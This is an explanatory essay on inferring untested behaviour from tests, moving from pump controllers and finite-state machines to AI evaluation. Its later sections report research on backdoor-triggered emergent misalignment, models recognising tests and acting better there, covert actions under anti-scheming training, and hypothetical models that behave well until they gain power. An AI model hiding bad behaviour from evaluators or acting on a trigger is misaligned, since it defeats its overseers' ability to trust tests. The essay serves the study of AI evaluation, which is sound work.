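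Reichenbach claimed that the system of scientific inductions has an even better justification than a single induction, and called it "the best posit we know concerning the future". He thought mathematics alone could show that the system leads to success sooner. Carbon is a counterexample if this claim is meant to cover every case. At ordinary pressure, the induction along carbon's own row gave the right answer, and the induction from the other substances replaced it with a wrong one. Reichenbach could prove for the table only what he proved for a row, a guarantee about the limit, and the customer has just 50 models to go by.

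### A limit on the number of states

An engineer can limit what this machine could be instead of collecting evidence from other machines. The clearest results of this kind concern *finite-state machines*. Such a machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. The current state and the input alone determine the machine's output and its next state, which may be the same one. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what someone could find out about such a machine by giving it inputs and watching the outputs.

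Without further assumptions, no finite set of tests can show that a machine meets its specification. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain why in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has N inputs, a machine could behave as specified for the first N, and so pass every test, but behave differently after that.

Testers therefore choose a *fault domain*, the set of machines they think the tested one might be. This is usually the set of machines with at most m states. A set of tests is *m-complete* if every machine in that domain that passes the tests behaves as specified on every sequence of inputs.

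Vaandrager and Melse use a turnstile as an example. It has two inputs, a coin and a push. When it is locked, a push has no effect except the response "locked". A coin unlocks it without any visible response, and the next push gets the response "free". Suppose that it then locks again, and that a second coin in an unlocked turnstile changes nothing. If the tester can reset it before each test and knows that it has at most two states, three tests are enough:

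1. Push, push. The responses should be "locked" and "locked".
2. Coin, coin, push. The last response should be "free".
3. Coin, push, push. The pushes should give "free" and then "locked".

The turnstile responds differently to a push at the start than to a push after one coin, so it is in a different state each time, and by assumption it has only these two states. Each state can receive two inputs, and the three tests cover all four combinations of state and input. The final push in each test identifies the state the machine has reached. The tester therefore knows how the turnstile responds to any sequence of coins and pushes. This inference from a few observed cases to infinitely many unobserved ones is deductively valid, given the assumption that the machine has only two states.

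M. P. Vasilevskii and, independently, Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design*, turned this into a general procedure, now called the W-method. The tester brings the machine into each state in the specification, tries every sequence of up to k + 1 inputs from there, and follows each sequence with inputs that distinguish the states. Here k is the largest number of extra states the machine may have beyond those in the specification. The turnstile requires 3 × 2ᵏ tests, which is 3 with no extra states, 6 with one, 3,072 with ten and over three million with twenty.

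Moore had already explained this growth with machines that work like combination locks. A lock that opens after the right sequence of twenty presses on two buttons needs only about twenty states, but there are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and the tester may try the right one last.

The method's weakness is its bound. Vaandrager and Melse call the interest in m-complete tests "somewhat surprising", because testers who can't look inside a machine usually can't sensibly assume it has only a few extra states. Each yes-or-no variable in its memory may double the number of states. The machine that goes wrong on its 1,001st input has to count to 1,000, which takes only ten such variables. To rule it out by the W-method, the tester of the turnstile would have to allow for about a thousand extra states and run some 3 × 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tests, a number with more than 300 digits.

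The same difficulty arises for people who reconstruct an unknown machine from its behaviour. According to *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), they often assume that the real machine has at most k more states than their current reconstruction. A failed test proves the reconstruction wrong, but if all the tests pass, the conclusion that it is right depends on k being large enough.

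In 1964 the computer scientist Frederick Hennie called for tests that remain practical when the number of states may grow appreciably. Vaandrager and Melse respond with another fault domain. They assume that every state of the machine lies within k inputs of a state reached by one of a chosen set of standard input sequences. The number of states may then grow exponentially with k. For the turnstile with k = 1, the same six tests that covered machines with three states also cover machines with up to five, provided every state is within one input of either the start state or the state after one coin. Vaandrager and Melse prove that several established methods, including the W-method, already give this stronger guarantee, but that three others do not always do so.

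The new assumption is easier to defend when faults lie close to normal use, but it isn't simply weaker than the old one. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) gives an example in which it excludes machines that a bound on the number of states would include. It also excludes the machine that goes wrong on its 1,001st input, unless k is very large.

For the pump, the more basic restriction is that these theorems only justify inferences from tested sequences to untested sequences of the same inputs, so tests that use only coins and pushes can't show what frost would do. Chow limited his claims to control structures that finite-state machines can model, which include the controller's program but not its relay. At room temperature, a technician can disconnect the temperature sensor and send the chip a signal that means −20 °C. With that signal among the inputs, a complete set of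 tests could settle how the program behaves in a cold cellar, but not whether the relay sticks.

### Uniformity hypotheses in software testing

Software testers have to draw conclusions about inputs they haven't tested, because a program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. In 1991 the computer scientists Gilles Bernot, Marie-Claude Gaudel and Bruno Marre proposed that testers write down the assumptions that justify stopping. In their method, a tester starts from the exhaustive set of tests, which would settle whether the program is correct but is too large to run. The tester then adds hypotheses about the program until a small set of tests would settle the question if the hypotheses were true.

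One such assumption is the *uniformity hypothesis*, under which the tester divides the inputs into groups and assumes that if the program is right for one member of a group, it is right for all of them. Another is the *regularity hypothesis*, that a program which is right for all inputs up to a certain size is right for larger ones. Someone who has tried a sorting program on every arrangement of up to four items might assume that it can sort four thousand, but this would be wrong if the program has room for only 256 items.

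*Testing from Finite State Machines* applies a uniformity hypothesis to Qui-Donc, a French telephone service that gives the name and address belonging to a number. Testers can't try every number in the directory. Of the emergency numbers, they try only the fire brigade's, 18, and assume that if the service handles one emergency number correctly, it handles all of them correctly. A footnote adds that for a safety-critical application they would instead test every emergency number. Testing every member is sensible when a group has only a handful, but the pump's customer can't test every temperature between −20 and 0 °C.

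The customer could hypothesize that all temperatures from −20 to 40 °C form one group. A single warm pass would then be enough, and the other 2,999 tests would be unnecessary. But this assumes what the customer wanted to know. Writing the hypothesis down is still useful because other people can then look for reasons to split the group. For example, water freezes at 0 °C, and the relay's data sheet may give a lowest permitted temperature.

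Bernot, Gaudel and Marre looked for such divisions in the specification, which describes what the program is supposed to do. The program may contain divisions that the specification doesn't. Suppose the controller stores the temperature in a memory location that can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255. At 20 °C it stores 20. At −20 °C it stores 236, because numbers below zero wrap round to the top of the range, and it then acts as if the cellar were at 236 °C. The specification doesn't mark zero as special. Running 3,000 tests at warm temperatures would not reveal the fault, but a programmer would find it in minutes by reading the code.

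William Howden proved in 1976 that no procedure can examine a program and its specification and work out, for every program, which finite set of tests is enough. A sufficient set always exists, and it needs only one test, but there is no general way to find that test. If the program is correct, any test will do, and if it is not, an input on which it fails will do.

No procedure can supply, for every program and specification, a finite set of tests that settles whether the program meets the specification. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. Take any program M, and write a second program that accepts a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. Suppose the specification requires the output 0 for every n. The second program meets this specification exactly when M never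 stops, so anyone with a finite set of tests that settled the matter could run them and find out whether M ever stops.

Howden's result doesn't apply where testers know enough about the program beforehand. Two exceptions are the turnstile with at most two states and a program that computes a polynomial of known maximum degree. For example, if the controller sets the motor speed by a formula a + bt, where t is the temperature, results at two temperatures determine a and b, and therefore the speed at −20 °C. If the formula might also contain a term ct², the tester needs results at three temperatures. In both examples, the tests can identify the program only because the tester already knows what kind of program it is.

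### Extrapolation from mechanisms

Engineers would normally say they trust a controller in the cold because they know how it works. Daniel Steel examined this kind of reasoning in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), mostly with examples from biology. Suppose researchers test a substance on rats to learn its effect on people. The inference is sound if the mechanism is the same in both. But to find that out, they seem to need to study the mechanism in people, and if they could do that, they would hardly need the rats. Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*.

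He thinks people can often escape it, because they don't have to compare everything. They first work out the mechanism in the animal, stage by stage, and then compare only the stages where a relevant difference is likely. They can also save work by concentrating on late stages, because a difference at an early stage affects the outcome only if it makes a difference further along.

Aflatoxin, a poison from mould on nuts and grain, causes liver cancer in rats but hardly any in mice. In rats, mice and people, liver enzymes first convert the poison into a compound that damages DNA. Other enzymes then make this compound harmless, and these are far more effective in mice than in rats or people. Researchers could compare the enzymes in samples of liver tissue, without feeding aflatoxin to anyone, and the results suggest that rats are a better guide than mice to the poison's effect on people.

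The engineer can proceed in the same way. The sensor sends a signal to the chip, which sends a current to the relay's coil. The coil then closes the contacts, which switch on the pump. If cold disrupts the sensor, the chip or the coil, it can cause a flood only by keeping the contacts from closing at the right time. It may therefore be enough to put the controller's circuit board in a freezer overnight and watch the contacts, without a pump or any water. This only partly escapes the circle, since somebody still has to test something in the cold. But the test costs less than a flooded cellar, and its result is the sort of local fact that Norton thinks justifies inductions.

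This reasoning assumes that the engineer knows every route by which cold could cause a flood. If ice blocks the narrow pipe to the pressure sensor, the contacts may open and close perfectly in response to a false reading. Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson argued in 2013 that people's knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete in this way and that mechanisms can behave paradoxically. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of danger, so doctors prescribed drugs that successfully suppressed them, but overlooked another way the drugs affected survival. In a trial that began in the late 1980s, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo.

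### Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim gave reasoning of this kind a mathematical form in a series of papers from 2011 onwards. Their method starts with a diagram of what influences what, in which the researcher marks every variable whose behaviour may differ between the place of the study and the place where people want to use the result. In the simplest case, the only relevant difference is in how often some factor z takes each of its values. The result then carries over by the formula

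P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z),

where the sum runs over all values of z. P stands for probabilities in the original setting and P\* for those in the new one, and "do(x)" means that someone brings x about instead of merely observing it. In words, one takes the effect for each value of z from the old setting and weights it by how common that value is in the new one.

For the pump, x is starting a run, and y is a failure. Suppose the customer puts the controller in a heated box but leaves its battery outside. Frost then affects the controller only through the battery's voltage, which is z. Of the 3,000 warm tests, 2,900 were at normal voltage and 100 at low voltage, and all of them passed. In frost, the voltage is low in 60 per cent of runs.

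| Voltage | Warm tests passed | 95 per cent bound on the failure rate | Share of runs in frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2,900 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| Low | 100 | 0.030 | 0.6 |

The formula gives a bound of 0.4 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.030, or about 0.018, for the failure rate in frost. The confidence that both bounds hold at once is at least 90 per cent. The result is eighteen times the bound for all 3,000 warm tests together, because most of those tests were run at normal voltage, which is less common in winter. Another 2,900 tests at low voltage would bring the bound down to about 0.001, while another million at normal voltage would leave it near 0.018. The engineer could run all the low-voltage tests at 20 °C.

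Here warm tests do support a conclusion about frost, and more tests support it better. This doesn't conflict with the argument about unchanged ratios, because by drawing the diagram the customer has given a probability of zero to any fault that frost causes other than through the voltage. If the diagram includes an arrow from frost directly to failure, Pearl and Bareinboim's theory implies that no formula can give the failure rate in frost from warm tests alone. The warm results can't show whether the arrow belongs there, so the customer has to judge that from the design of the box and how likely the heater is to break down.

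The formula also requires results for every value of z that occurs in the new setting. If frost sometimes lowers the battery's voltage further than in any test, one of the terms in the sum is unknown. For the same reason, the customer can't let z be the temperature, because the formula would then require the failure rate at −20 °C, which is what the customer is trying to estimate.

### A bound with a term that nobody can measure in the warm

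Researchers in machine learning have looked for a bound that requires no diagram. They might train a program to sort book reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, and then want to know how many mistakes it will make with reviews of kitchen appliances. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a theorem about this. It concerns a class of rules for predicting results, and it holds for every rule in the class:

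error in the new conditions ≤ error in the old conditions + D + λ.

D measures how much the old and new conditions differ, relative to the class of rules. Any two rules in the class may disagree about some cases, and those cases may be more probable in one set of conditions than in the other. D is the largest such difference in probability across all pairs of rules. Estimating it requires examples from both conditions but no results. For the pump, a list of temperatures would be enough.

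λ is the smallest total error, old plus new, that any single rule in the class achieves. If it is large, no rule in the class works well in both conditions. Estimating it takes results from the new conditions, so no quantity of old test data can supply it.

The customer's rule is "always predict a pass", so its error is the controller's failure rate. The error was zero in the warm tests. The theorem's implications for a run at −20 °C depend on the class this rule belongs to.

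Suppose first that the class has only two members, "always predict a pass" and "always predict a failure". They disagree about every run, warm or cold, so D is zero even if the cold causes failures. "Always predict a pass" has the smaller total error, which is zero in the warm plus the failure rate in the cold. λ is therefore the cold failure rate, and the theorem bounds the cold failure rate only by itself.

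A larger class contains every rule that predicts a pass above some temperature and a failure below it. If the controller has such a threshold, one of these rules is always right, and λ is zero. But the rules with thresholds at −30 and −10 °C disagree about every run at −20 °C and about no warm run, so D is 1 and the bound on the cold failure rate is 100 per cent.

What the customer doesn't know is captured entirely by λ for the small class and entirely by D for the larger one. The theorem is more useful where old and new conditions overlap. If a fifth of the winter's runs take place in frost and the rest resemble the warm tests, D for the threshold rules is 0.2. The controller then fails in at most 20 per cent of the winter's runs, provided it has a threshold. That limit is just the share of runs in frost, so the theorem still doesn't rule out failure in all of them.

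Ben-David and colleagues also analysed the effect of adding a few results from the new conditions to many from the old. Those few can help a great deal, because they provide direct evidence about the part of the bound that old data can't measure. If the engineer gets access to a cold chamber, 59 independent runs at −20 °C without a failure would put the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate at that temperature just below 5 per cent, without any assumption about how cold runs resemble warm ones.

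## Judging what tests of an AI model show

A few dozen runs in a cold chamber would settle most of the customer's doubts about the pump, but nobody can test a language model under every condition in which people use it. A language model is a program that produces text. A company trains it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its outputs resemble good examples. People use the same program to check a contract, write software or talk about a divorce. Before releasing it, the company tests it on some queries and draws a conclusion about all the others.

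Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a conclusion about how a model will behave in untested cases is always a prediction, and that this prediction is very hard to make for general-purpose systems. People can combine tasks however they like, for example by asking for the solution to an equation as a Latin poem. If uses differ in ten respects, with ten possibilities for each, there are ten billion combinations, and each further respect with ten possibilities multiplies that number by ten. Even with only ten respects, 3,000 tests cover fewer than one in three million combinations.

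Burden would therefore like testers to measure abilities instead of averaging scores. If a program solves 80 per cent of the mazes in a test, testers can infer little about how it will do on other mazes. But if it solves every maze up to a certain size and none above it, they can predict its results on mazes they never tried. This prediction relies on a threshold law like the one for the controller, with size in place of temperature, and the law needs the same kind of support. Burden imagines a chess computer that no threshold of difficulty describes, because it beats the world champion and loses to an amateur.

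### Endlessly many functions fit the same tests

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks that no amount of testing can give anyone a reason to expect a language model to be safe. He published the argument in the journal *AI & Society* and summarised it in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Tests cover finitely many of the situations that a model could face, and the number of those situations has no limit.
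2. For any safe function that the model may have learned, endlessly many others give the same outputs in the tested situations and harmful outputs elsewhere.
3. So the tests can't show which of these functions the model has learned.
4. So passing the tests is no reason to expect safe behaviour elsewhere.

Arvan compares two functions. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and to lie from then on. All the evidence from before that date fits both. The date has passed, but a later one would work as well. He adds that looking inside the model doesn't help, because researchers can observe its inner workings, like its behavior, in only some situations.

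Steps 1 and 2 are true. They are Goodman's riddle about "grue", applied to software. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses a related puzzle, which the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Their past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quus", which gives the same results as addition for smaller numbers and 5 for all others. The past sums therefore don't determine whether the answer to 68 plus 57 should be 125 or 5. The paper uses this puzzle to argue against the idea that a model trained on a finite record of past uses could capture what a word means.

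But Kripke's sceptic was talking about people, so if the argument shows that a language model hasn't grasped addition, it shows the same about everyone who learned addition from finitely many examples. Arguments of this type apply to nearly everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* discusses Goodman's riddle alongside Descartes's evil demon, who could give us all our present experiences even if there were no rocks or trees.

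The same reasoning applies to aircraft. Every flight so far fits the hypothesis that wings produce lift, but also the hypothesis that they will stop producing it next New Year's Eve. If step 4 followed from step 3, nobody would have a reason to trust a plane to fly. Arvan rejects that conclusion because, he says, engineers know *why* aircraft and cars pass their tests. For example, a car protects its passengers because its designers shaped the frame to absorb the force of a crash. He thinks nobody has this kind of knowledge about a language model.

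That is reasonable, but it changes the argument. Engineers learned how frames absorb force from finitely many pieces of steel, and steel might also stop behaving that way on New Year's Eve. If finite evidence can tell them why a frame holds, the endless supply of rival functions can't be what prevents researchers from learning why a model tells the truth. The remaining claim, that people now know little about the insides of these models, may well be correct, but it doesn't prove that they will never know more, as Arvan claims.

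His remedy has the same problem. He recommends treating AI as we treat one another, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But anyone who expects deterrence to work on a model is relying on cases where it has worked, and a model that yields to deterrence only until it can escape would have behaved the same way in those cases.

Arvan also concludes that a model is always far more likely to be misaligned than aligned, because misaligned functions far outnumber aligned ones. But as with the no-free-lunch theorems, the number of possibilities doesn't determine how probable any of them is.

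A narrower version of the argument survives. When a sceptic proposes "quus", a tester can check by asking for 68 plus 57. Nobody can do this for Arvan's second function, because no test has given a model power over humanity, which is a new kind of case. There is also a reason to take this function seriously that doesn't apply to "lift until New Year's Eve". A model that could plan, and whose training had left it with a harmful goal, would do better at that goal by behaving well in tests, whereas a wing gains nothing by hiding a weakness. Since such a model would be expected to pass, further passes don't change the relative probability of the rival hypotheses, just as frost faults didn't for the pump. The probability of the harmful hypothesis therefore depends heavily on how probable it was before testing, and only knowledge of how models come to behave as they do can help estimate that.

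### What training and a look inside can add

Training gives some grounds for thinking that a network learned one rule rather than another. A rule that depends on the date requires the network to track the date, and if the training examples never reward this, one might expect the network to learn a simpler rule instead. But this depends on which rule is simpler for the network, and people have been bad at guessing that.

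In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for computer code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code. On a selection of these questions, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model almost never did.

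In one control, the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples did not give harmful answers to other questions, although the code was the same. In another version, the code in the training examples was flawed only when the request contained a certain trigger. That model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise, so testers who didn't know the trigger would have passed it.

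In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for a cause and reported an internal signal that resembles a "toxic persona". Strengthening this signal made a model's answers worse, and weakening it improved them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored normal behaviour.

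These results are a problem for anyone who tests a model on code and draws conclusions about code alone. They are also evidence against the assumption behind Arvan's counting argument, that training picks at random from all the functions that fit the examples. If it did, lessons about code would have no particular effect on answers about anything else, but the model's outputs on different subjects are related. A fault with broad effects has many chances to show up, which is a good reason to make tests varied as well as numerous. The model with the trigger shows that such tests can still miss a fault, though its makers did have to train the trigger in.

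Wang's study belongs to *interpretability* research, which tries to work out from a model's parameters and internal signals how it produces its outputs. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that safety requires this kind of research, because people can anticipate a system's response to new inputs only if they understand how the whole system is organised. Explanations of single outputs don't give them that understanding. Arvan says engineers have it for cars.

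People dispute whether researchers can deliver it. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), holds that years of work have given no insight into how AI behaves. It notes that researchers at Google DeepMind had just given lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's signals into parts that people can label. Wang and colleagues used this technique, so "no insight" seems too harsh. Still, *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025), which argues that interpretability should be a central aim of AI development, concedes that what a model represents may not match human concepts. An engineer who opens the pump controller already knows what a relay is, but a researcher who labels a signal "honesty" has inferred the label from the cases in which the signal was active, and the signal may stand for something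 else in the next case. Strengthening and weakening the signal, as Wang and colleagues did, is a much better check than watching it, but it covers only one route to bad behaviour. There may be others, like the ice in the pump's pressure pipe.

### Proving that a model can, and that it won't

Most decisions about releasing a model currently rely on how it behaves in tests. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) classify the conclusions that people draw from these tests.

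| Conclusion about the model | Can tests support it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It can do a certain task | Yes | One success is enough |
| It will do about as well on other questions from the same set | Yes | The questions have the same source |
| People can't use it to do serious harm | In principle | Testers would have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses |
| It can't do a certain task | No | Someone may find a better way of getting it to |
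| Its successors won't be dangerous | No | Warning signs need not come first |
| It won't act on harmful aims of its own | No | It may behave differently outside tests |

The asymmetry between "can" and "can't" is partly a matter of logic. One break-in proves that a model can break into a system, but the claim that it can't covers every way of asking, with every tool. Barnett and Thiergart give an example of how wrong a "can't" claim can be. In one published test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a certain class of software flaws. When other researchers put better supporting software around the same model, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

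Showing that a model is safe means showing that it won't do harm, which is even harder. Testers sometimes put a model in a situation where it could apparently do harm unnoticed. If it does, they have evidence that it is unsafe. But Barnett and Thiergart think that harmless behavior in such a test is not robust evidence of safety, because a capable model might detect that it is being tested.

Tests still provide some evidence in the three cases marked "No". If skilled testers with full access to a model spend months trying to get it to show an ability, they are less likely to fail if the ability is within easy reach. Likewise, if a model avoids the traps, it isn't the careless kind that would have fallen into them. Passing raises the probability of safety in the way that the first few hundred warm tests did for the pump, and then stops raising it. Barnett and Thiergart's claims about the remaining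 uncertainty are well supported. They also have a good reason for treating misuse as the easier problem. To assess misuse, testers need to find only what other people could find, while a model acting on its own might use abilities that no person had thought to look for.

### Forecasting rare outputs

Research on same-source inference, the second row of the table, has made real progress. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send deployed models billions a day. Even if a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the confidence bound still allows up to 300 failures in every 100,000 queries.

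To do better, the researchers use more information from each test than whether the model passed. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal thousands of times and then a harmful answer. The chance of a harmful answer is the query's *elicitation probability*. The researchers can often calculate it, or something close to it, from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a specific harmful answer, without waiting for that answer to occur. It can show how close a model that passes a test is to failing, just as the relay's closing time could show that a passing controller was getting close to failure.

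They then look at how the worst queries get worse as the number of queries grows. Let pₙ be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Their forecast assumes that −ln pₙ shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this. In an invented example where the factor is one half:

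| One query in … | −ln pₙ | Elicitation probability pₙ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.0000001 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 0.14 |

Someone with 1,000 test queries can estimate the top two rows but has to forecast the others. If the model answered each of the 1,000 queries once, almost certainly none of the answers would be harmful. Yet the worst of 100,000 queries would get a harmful answer about one time in seven.

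Jones and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and on the base versions of both, using queries that asked how to make dangerous substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each instruction they gave the generator. They then fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test set, used it to forecast the result on a much larger set, and compared the forecast with the actual result. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result.

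Across all the sizes Jones and colleagues tried, their forecasts of the worst query missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method missed by 2.4, a factor of about 250. Their forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for the simpler method. They also report that 72 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average, so a developer who relies on a single forecast is taking a considerable chance.

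Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that testing one answer per query can miss many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five smaller models. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most probable word at each step, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent.

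Drawing 10,000 answers from a model takes a lot of computation, so researchers estimated the rate of harmful answers from a smaller sample. They altered each model's internal signals to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from that, and corrected for the difference in each answer's probability between the two versions. Suppose that 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as probable there as in the original. Each harmful answer then counts as a thousandth of an answer, so the estimated rate for the original is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. The estimates agreed with brute-force sampling and needed a tenth to a twentieth as many answers.

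Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A tester who treats all wordings of a question as one group, and tries only one of them, is relying on a false uniformity hypothesis. However, they report good forecasts for requests they had held back, again using extreme value theory.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that their worst failures become easier to forecast. During training, each set of tasks is divided at random into a small part for making the forecast and a large part that stands in for later use. If this works well, the agents would show detectable warning signs before their worst failures.

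The main weakness of all these methods, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge, is the assumption that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. This was true in their experiments because one generator wrote both sets, but the public's queries don't come from that generator. Queries from a trial release would be closer to those the public will send later, but they note that even these don't account for changes over time.

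### Models that recognise a test

Testing the model on a random sample of real queries would solve much of this problem, provided that the model responds to a query in the same way whether or not it is a test. We can take this for granted with a pump. "Pail", the invented word for passing in tests and failing elsewhere, was only a philosophical hypothetical because the pump's controller could not distinguish the test bench from a cellar. A language model can often tell when it is being tested, since test questions tend to be recognizable.

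Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it classifies a situation as a test, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of other cases. If it never mistakes ordinary use for a test, it will misbehave in 10 per cent of ordinary use, but its rate of misbehaviour in tests will depend on what share of them it recognises.

| Share of tests recognised | Failures expected in 3,000 tests | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
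| None | 300 | 10% |
| 80% | 60 | 10% |
| 99% | 3 | 10% |
| All | 0 | 10% |

The tests and the later cases no longer have the same source, even if somebody drew the topics of both at random from the same pool. In the third row, the straight rule puts the failure rate at one in a thousand, which is a hundred times too low. The confidence bound is no better, and more tests of the same kind would only make people more confident in the wrong rate.

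This can happen only if a model can recognise tests and behaves differently when it does. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) measured the ability to recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the real test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent by chance.

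Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to try to train models out of covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, September 2025). In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent over a wide range of tests. The improvement may be smaller outside tests, because the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the situation was probably a test. In one experimental training run, the share of cases with such a remark rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

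The researchers altered the model's reasoning to check whether the remarks affected its behaviour. Covert actions became less frequent when the reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more frequent when it treated the situation as real. Some of the improvement may therefore occur only in tests. The remarks alone can't show how much, because a model may classify a situation as a test without writing that down. The 20.6 per cent figure is therefore a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test.

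These results show that the tested and untested cases did not come from the same source, as the inference had assumed, and that the difference made the models look better. They don't show that the models were pursuing a hidden plan, since people with nothing to hide also drive more carefully behind a police car. Testers can respond by making tests more realistic, by replaying real requests, or by suppressing the internal signals that accompany a model's recognition of a test and seeing what changes. Replaying requests comes closest to Reichenbach's single series of cases, but it works less well for long tasks, where a model acts on real files or bank accounts and the tester has to fake the consequences.

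### Models that get replaced

Companies keep replacing their language models, often under much the same name, but a test record describes only the version that the testers had. If it takes four months to establish a bound on a model's failure rate, and the company replaces the model every three, the bound always describes a model that is no longer in use. This problem arises even without Hume's doubt about whether bread that nourished people yesterday will nourish them tomorrow, since Hume assumed that it would still be bread.

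A conclusion about a model can become false even if the model's parameters don't change. Anyone who had concluded from GPT-4 Turbo's first result that it was harmless would have been wrong once better supporting software came out for the same model.

People can still reason from one version to the next, as the pump's manufacturer did from 50 earlier models in the cold chamber. This requires the new version to be similar enough to the old ones to be grouped with them, and developers try to make it different. A forecast about Claude 3 Haiku is of little interest once people have stopped using it, but the claim that the worst queries follow a regular curve is about language models in general. The work by Angell and colleagues, which used other models and another way of measuring risk, gives that claim some support. There are few such results so far, but they remain relevant when a new model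 is released.

### Scoring the people who make the predictions

The developers' own judgement also outlasts the model. Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes to test it. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, describes how this might work if developers needed a licence to release certain models:

1. The developer submits a model with the results of its own tests.
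2. The regulator prepares further tests, more varied than the developer's, and describes them in detail.
3. The developer predicts for each whether the model will succeed, without being able to run it.
4. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

If the developer answers only about half of the yes-or-no questions correctly, it doesn't understand how its results carry over to untested cases. The regulator might then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or refuse the licence. This is similar to Schurz's prediction game, with the developer as one of the methods in the pool.

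If a model succeeds at 95 per cent of the tasks, someone who always predicts success will be right 95 per cent of the time and may understand nothing about the model. Chan suggests comparing the developer's score with that of a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size. This would reveal when a high score requires little understanding. Underestimating a model's abilities is usually more dangerous than overestimating them, but a regulator who penalises underestimates more heavily gives developers a reason to exaggerate. Chan would therefore have the regulator grade developers' reasoning as well as their predictions.

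He admits that the exercise may not be worth the trouble. A developer who is unsure could skip the predictions and just run the additional tests. If the model did well on them, the developer might be justified in trusting it even though some results had been surprising. It may also turn out that nobody can predict such results, in which case scoring individual developers would be pointless.

However, additional tests alone give the developer a longer record without measuring how well the developer extrapolates from such a record. The two engineers who disagreed about frost had identical scores because every test had been run in warm conditions. Chan's regulator would deliberately choose tasks and tools that the developer hadn't tried, which is the only way to tell such engineers apart. This works for any condition the regulator can create, but a developer could get every one of these predictions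 right and still have no score for predicting what its model would do in charge of a country's power stations.
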